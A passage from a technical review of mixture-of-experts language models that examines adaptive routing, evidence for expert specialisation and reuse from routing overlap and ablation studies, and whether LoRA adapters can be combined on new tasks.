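Such routers can save computation. In *ProbMoE* (2026), a model that learned how many experts to open performed about as well as a version with a fixed number, while opening fewer experts. It opened more experts for rare tokens than for common ones, as the ReLU models did. The paper suggests that the meanings of rare tokens are more ambiguous or depend more on combining information.

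A top-p router may open more experts for a token because the token needs them, or because the token is rare and the router has had little training on it. The gate shares don't distinguish these cases. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 can mean that a token needs both experts, or that it needs one and the router has not learned which. *GeMoE* has the same problem because it sets the number of experts from the entropy of the gates, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. A more direct test would be to train such a router on SRAVEN and check whether it opens more experts as the number of rules grows.

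A network that can open several experts will not necessarily do so. Ghosh and colleagues trained top-p routers with four experts and p = 0.7 on outputs from a fixed Transformer. In one setting, the average number of open experts was about 1.21 after training on 8,000 examples and 1.03 after 800,000. This resembles the tendency of softmax weights to concentrate on one option, although they do not attribute the result to any particular cause.

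Varying the number of experts also makes a model harder to run efficiently. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* warns that difficult tokens can arrive together, so a limit on the average number of experts does not prevent occasional long delays. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies top-p routing to trained models but limits computation by never activating more experts than the model's default number.

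Models that activate a fixed number of experts per token have moved towards activating more experts from much larger pools. Mixtral activates 2 of 8 experts and DBRX activates 4 of 16, both a quarter of the pool, while Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896, or less than 2%. This trend is broadly consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that larger models do best with more and relatively smaller active experts. It is not evidence that developers match the number of experts to the difficulty of a task, since Kimi K3 activates 16 routed experts for every token, whatever the task.

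## Evidence of reuse in language models

A model that activates many experts per token has many opportunities to reuse them. It is hard to establish whether an expert does the same work each time it is active, because researchers don't know the true components of language as they know the weights of a teacher network. The evidence is indirect and comes from which experts are active for which text, what they add to the output, and how the model performs without them.

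### The same experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that three language models use much the same experts for very different subjects. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

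For each question, they recorded the router's softmax shares at the last token in every layer. They averaged these shares over each domain's questions and took the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number of experts the model normally opens. The overlap between two domains is the Jaccard similarity of their sets, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of eight with s experts in common, it equals s/(16 − s), so an overlap of 0.87 means that two domains share about 7.4 of their top eight experts.

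| Model | Routed experts per layer | k | Overall overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.867 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

Even the lowest value, 0.53 in Qwen3, corresponds to about 5.5 shared experts out of eight. Two random sets of eight from Qwen3's 128 experts would share 0.5 experts on average.

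Wang and colleagues then looked in each layer for what they call a standing committee. An expert qualified if it was in the top set of at least eight of the nine domains and no other candidate had both a better average rank and a steadier one. The committees had one to five members and received between 14% and 70% of the routing weight, depending on the layer. In OLMoE's last layer, for example, three of the 64 experts received 44%, whereas an even split would have given them 5%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also formed committees, although it has two further experts that process every token and are meant to handle the work common to all texts.

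The paper's layer-by-layer figures show that the committees received most of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's, although the paper describes them as consistently receiving most of it.

### Why overlap between subjects is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues conclude that experts specialise much less than people commonly believe. But an expert can specialise in an operation rather than a subject. If it only closes brackets, for example, it can appear unspecialised because text on every subject needs that operation. The gate's selections alone do not establish what an expert does.

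The study itself contains signs that some experts have such narrow functions. Question words such as "which" and common words such as "the" and "in" went to the same experts in the committee across subjects, while technical terms went to many different experts.

Measuring routing at the last token may also have raised the overlap, because in a multiple-choice prompt that token is probably much the same whatever the subject. A second test by Wang and colleagues supports this suspicion. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with large shares of the routing weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers listed for both tests, the MMLU committees had 32 members, of which only eight also belonged to the web-text committee of the same layer. Small dominant committees therefore seem to be common, but their membership depends on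 the kind of text.

### Experts with narrow roles

The evidence that experts specialise comes largely from single tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3 and ERNIE-4.5. For each expert, the researchers found the passages where its gated output was largest, because an expert can add almost nothing even when its gate is open. A language model received 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role. A second language model tested the description by using it to pick out other passages in which the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

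Many of the experts' roles were narrow. One OLMoE expert helps complete chemical terms such as "glutamine", and another raises the probability of terms from the rules of role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert responds to the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

A good description does not prove that an expert influences the output, so the researchers also wrote 20 test phrases for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In "the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should open at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word in its layer. But OLMoE opens only eight experts per layer, so ranking among the top eight mainly shows that the expert was open. The experts were closed 80% of the time on phrases written for other experts, while an expert chosen at random would be closed for 87.5% of tokens. The test is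 good evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert opens, but weaker evidence about what the expert contributes, except where it ranked first.

The paper also divides the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measures how far the tokens that an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was largest with 5,000 groups, which the paper takes as a sign that experts specialise in precise tasks rather than broad subjects. Part of this increase is automatic, because larger groups can average away differences that smaller ones reveal.

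*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports similarly specific roles for very small experts, each of which can only add more or less of one fixed pattern to the model's internal representation. When the same word appeared in a different context, 86% of its experts changed. Pairs of experts in different layers had nearly additive effects, but pairs in the same layer interfered with each other. This interference matters for composition because the experts that a router activates together are always in the same layer.

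### Closing experts to test their roles

Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse in small networks by removing weights and checking which tasks the networks then performed worse on. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, applied a similar test to Cohere's Command A+, which opens eight of 128 routed experts for each token. For each of six kinds of text, they selected the 16 experts whose routing was most concentrated on it, and they fixed these groups before closing any of them.

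A group counted as a module if it passed two tests. Closing it had to damage its own kind of text more than closing 16 random experts did, and its worst side effect could be at most a third as large as that damage. Side effects were measured in other languages for the language groups, and in one another's text for the other three groups. The table gives the damage as the increase in prediction loss. The middle column shows the increase a group had to exceed to pass the first test.

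| Group | Own text | Random threshold | Worst side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

An increase of 1.80 multiplies perplexity by six. On these averages, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics all pass, though Spanish does so narrowly. Only Arabic still passed after Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. When they counted correct answers instead, closing the mathematics group lowered scores by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on general questions, though these scores come from just 25 and 80 questions, respectively.

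Five of the six groups did more damage when closed than random experts did, so their experts matter for the text they are selected for. Most of them also matter for other text. However, the test may underestimate how modular the model is, because it appears to have closed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next, so such groups could miss modules that exist within single layers.

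Salomone and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B to check that it could find separate groups. Groups for different languages had an overlap of 0.60 with one another, but only 0.19 with groups for tasks. Wang and colleagues found an overlap of 0.87 between subjects in the same model. The results are compatible because the amount of sharing a study finds depends heavily on what it compares, and the nine subjects all came from the same English multiple-choice benchmark.

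The most widely shared experts are the obvious candidates for reuse, but the evidence on their importance conflicts. Wang and colleagues closed the "standing committee" of widely shared experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to more than 30%. In layer 10, where the committee is a single expert, accuracy fell to 9%. In Command A+, closing up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered the score on a harder version of MMLU by only about 11 points.

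The DeepSeek result is hard to interpret. Without the committee of layer 26, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, while guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that had merely lost knowledge should do better, so the intervention may have disrupted how it gives answers. Wang and colleagues also did not close random experts for comparison, which they list as a limitation.

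Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether an expert's popularity predicts its importance in five layers each of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. At each of 200 tokens, they ranked the open experts by a measure such as how often the model selects them. They removed the highest-ranked expert, then the lowest-ranked one instead, and compared the effects on the next-token prediction. None of the four measures they tried, which included the average gate, reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. Even the expert's gate for that particular token was a reliable predictor only in OLMoE's last layer, where the relationship was weak.

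Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight open experts from one OLMoE layer at a time. This raised perplexity by less than 9% in the five early and middle layers they tested, and by about 54% in the last layer. They attribute the small effects to redundancy among experts. But they measured only the prediction at the token where they removed the experts. Later tokens can use that token's representation through attention, so these figures may understate how much the experts matter.

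*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts behind a single fact, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Closing these experts disrupted the answer significantly more often than closing random ones. Closing experts identified for a different question was only 2–3% more disruptive than closing random ones, so the effect was largely specific to the question. The method failed in many cases, especially when the model knew the answer in more than 80% of the languages. The results are evidence of specialisation, but an expert that matters for one fact may not perform an operation that other tasks can use.

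### Training experts to separate

A different training objective might produce clear modules if ordinary training does not. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first show that the architecture allows such modules. They prove that a one-layer model with top-1 routing can give every task its own expert, where each task consists of a table of facts and some sentence patterns, such as "… is spoken widely in …". Attention separates the pattern from the subject of the sentence, and the router chooses an expert by the pattern alone. Each expert then needs only enough neurons for the patterns and facts of its own task.

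In experiments with 10 to 40 tasks and up to nine experts, however, training on next-word prediction spread each task over several experts. A standard additional loss that evens out the experts' workloads did not change this. Nandakumar and colleagues then assigned an expert to each task and added the loss

−log p,

averaged over all tokens, where p is the router's share for the assigned expert. Most tasks now went mainly to one expert.

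The added loss hardly affected accuracy. With 20 tasks and seven experts, accuracy was 89.6% without the loss and 91.2% with it, and the average gain across all 16 settings with more than one expert was about one point. Separating the experts therefore did not reduce average accuracy, but the tasks hardly required separate experts, since a single expert reached 86–89%. The method needs a task label for every token, and each sentence involves only one task, so the experiment does not test whether the separated experts can work together.

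*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries instead of task labels. Most documents stay on one subject, so during training each token's eight experts must come from a pool shared by the whole document. The router selects this pool by averaging the share it gives each expert over the document. The pool size varies at random from eight to all 127 routed experts, which prepares the model to work with groups of different sizes.

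EMO and a standard model of the same size were trained on a trillion tokens. For each subject, all but the most relevant experts were then deleted. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy on MMLU and its harder version.

| Experts kept | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 12.5% | 15 points | 3 points |

The full standard model scored 42% on MMLU, only 17 points above guessing, so a loss of 10 points is large. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly higher than the full standard model on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks.

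EMO routed tokens by topic, such as health or US politics, while the standard model routed them by features such as whether they were prepositions. This helps explain why the standard model needs most of its experts for any subject and fits the narrow roles that *The Expert Strikes Back* describes.

Experts that separate well by subject are not necessarily reusable. If medicine and economics both require percentages, training that keeps their experts apart may lead both groups to learn the same calculation. The EMO experiments do not test this. They come closest to recombination in a preliminary trial, where the researchers trained a group of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the group had alone.

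### Adapters that share skills

Researchers can test reuse more directly with adapters, small trainable modules added to a fixed model. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a weight matrix W to W + ABᵀ, where A and B are narrow matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and A and B have four columns each, W contains a million numbers and the adapter only 8,000.

Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, introduced a method later known as Polytropon. It learns a small stock of modules, called skills, together with a table that switches each skill on or off for each task. The skills can be LoRA adapters or other sets of changes to the weights. A table might look like this:

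| Task | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Detecting intent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarising | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model for dialogue is the fixed model plus the average of skills 1 and 2. Ponti and colleagues rejected top-k routing between tasks because complex tasks include simpler ones and so need more skills. To keep the table trainable, each entry is a random value between 0 and 1 during training, and the model learns how likely each entry is to be close to 1.

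Training can fail by switching on every skill for every task, which leaves all the skills general-purpose. Ponti and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to give the table a higher learning rate than the skills, much as Sandbrink and colleagues later did with their gates. The other was a statistical prior under which a task tends to use skills that many other tasks already use, but can also introduce new ones.

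"Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning" tested its method on eight levels of BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world. The method reached near-perfect success in fewer attempts than networks with fully shared or fully separate weights. It also learned faster than a version that was given the list of skills BabyAI's designers had used to build each level. On CrossFit, a collection of 160 language tasks, it adapted to new tasks from a few examples better than the methods it was compared with. These results showed that a learned table of which skills each task uses can be useful, but not that the table had found the true skills. Because the learned table outperformed the designers' own list, the advantage may have had another source.

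Later in 2022, *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* investigated that source. It introduces MHR, a variant that divides each adapter into blocks and mixes each block separately. The next table gives the average accuracies of two underlying models on new language tasks after training on a few examples.

| Method | Fitted to the new task | T5-XL | T0-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LoRA | Adapter | 66.0 | 67.4 |
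| Polytropon | Adapters and switches | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Polytropon | Switches only | 66.4 | 65.3 |
| MHR | Adapters and mixing weights | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| MHR | Mixing weights only | 68.3 | 68.4 |

Most of these averages have a standard deviation of about one point. When only its switches could change, Polytropon lost most of its advantage over a single adapter on one model and did worse than the single adapter on the other. MHR kept more of its advantage, so frozen adapters can be useful for new tasks if the model can mix them finely enough.

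The most informative test removed routing. The researchers averaged all of MHR's adapters into one and trained that average on the new task. It did about as well as MHR, so the benefit did not depend on selecting the right modules for the new task. They concluded that routing helps mainly during the initial training on many tasks, by reducing conflicts between the tasks' gradients.

Researchers have continued to use the design for other purposes. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) gives each player of a game a row in the table to represent the player's style.

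### Combining adapters on new questions

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether two adapters can solve a problem that neither can solve alone. One adapter was trained on who is married to whom, and the other on where people live. The test questions were about where a person's spouse lives. All the facts were false or invented, so the models could not have learned them earlier. The routing method Arrow weighted the adapters by how well they matched the model's representation of each token. Six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered between 1% and 9% of the questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step.

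Adding two adapters combines their changes to the model, but answering a two-step question requires applying one fact to the result of another. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, adding the adapters gives a mixture of two one-step answers instead of the two-step answer. They then tried to prepare the adapters for combination by adding examples about invented people to the adapters' training data.

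| Two-step examples added to training | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1–9% |
| Answers without reasoning, both adapters | 1–12% |
| Worked reasoning, one adapter | 9–35% |
| Worked reasoning, both adapters | 74–95% |
| Worked reasoning about other pairs of relations, both adapters | 43–92% |

In the last row, one adapter was trained to go from a person's spouse to the spouse's place of study, and the other from a parent–child relation to a home. Neither was trained on the step from a spouse to a home, yet five of the six models scored above 80%. Chen and colleagues conclude that combining adapters does not work for new tasks unless the training data already represent those tasks. Their result supports the weaker conclusion that the adapters need training in joining steps, but not in the exact combination tested. The models that learned to transform strings also improved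 much more when trained on chains of functions than on single functions.

Written reasoning also makes the problem easier in one respect. Once the model has written down the spouse's name, finding the home is a one-step question, so the two adapters can contribute one after the other. Success with written reasoning is therefore not evidence that the adapters can combine within a single step.

Chen and colleagues also combined adapters trained on two easier versions of a set of mathematics problems and tested them on a harder version. A small general-purpose model improved from 5% to 10% at best. A larger model specialised in mathematics fell from 68% to 34% with simple averaging and to 27% with Arrow. This model normally uses code to calculate, while the adapters had learned solutions in plain language, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the adapters suppressed its usual method. If so, the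 drop came more from interference with the underlying model than from a failure to combine skills.

Reusing independently trained adapters was still an open problem in 2026. *SCALE-LoRA* (2026) notes that existing systems focus on which adapters to retrieve and how to weight them, and examines how reliable the resulting combination is. According to *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026), merging methods must rebuild the whole combination whenever a new adapter is added, which changes the old skills again. The paper proposes freezing the existing adapters and training only the connections through which a new skill can draw on them.
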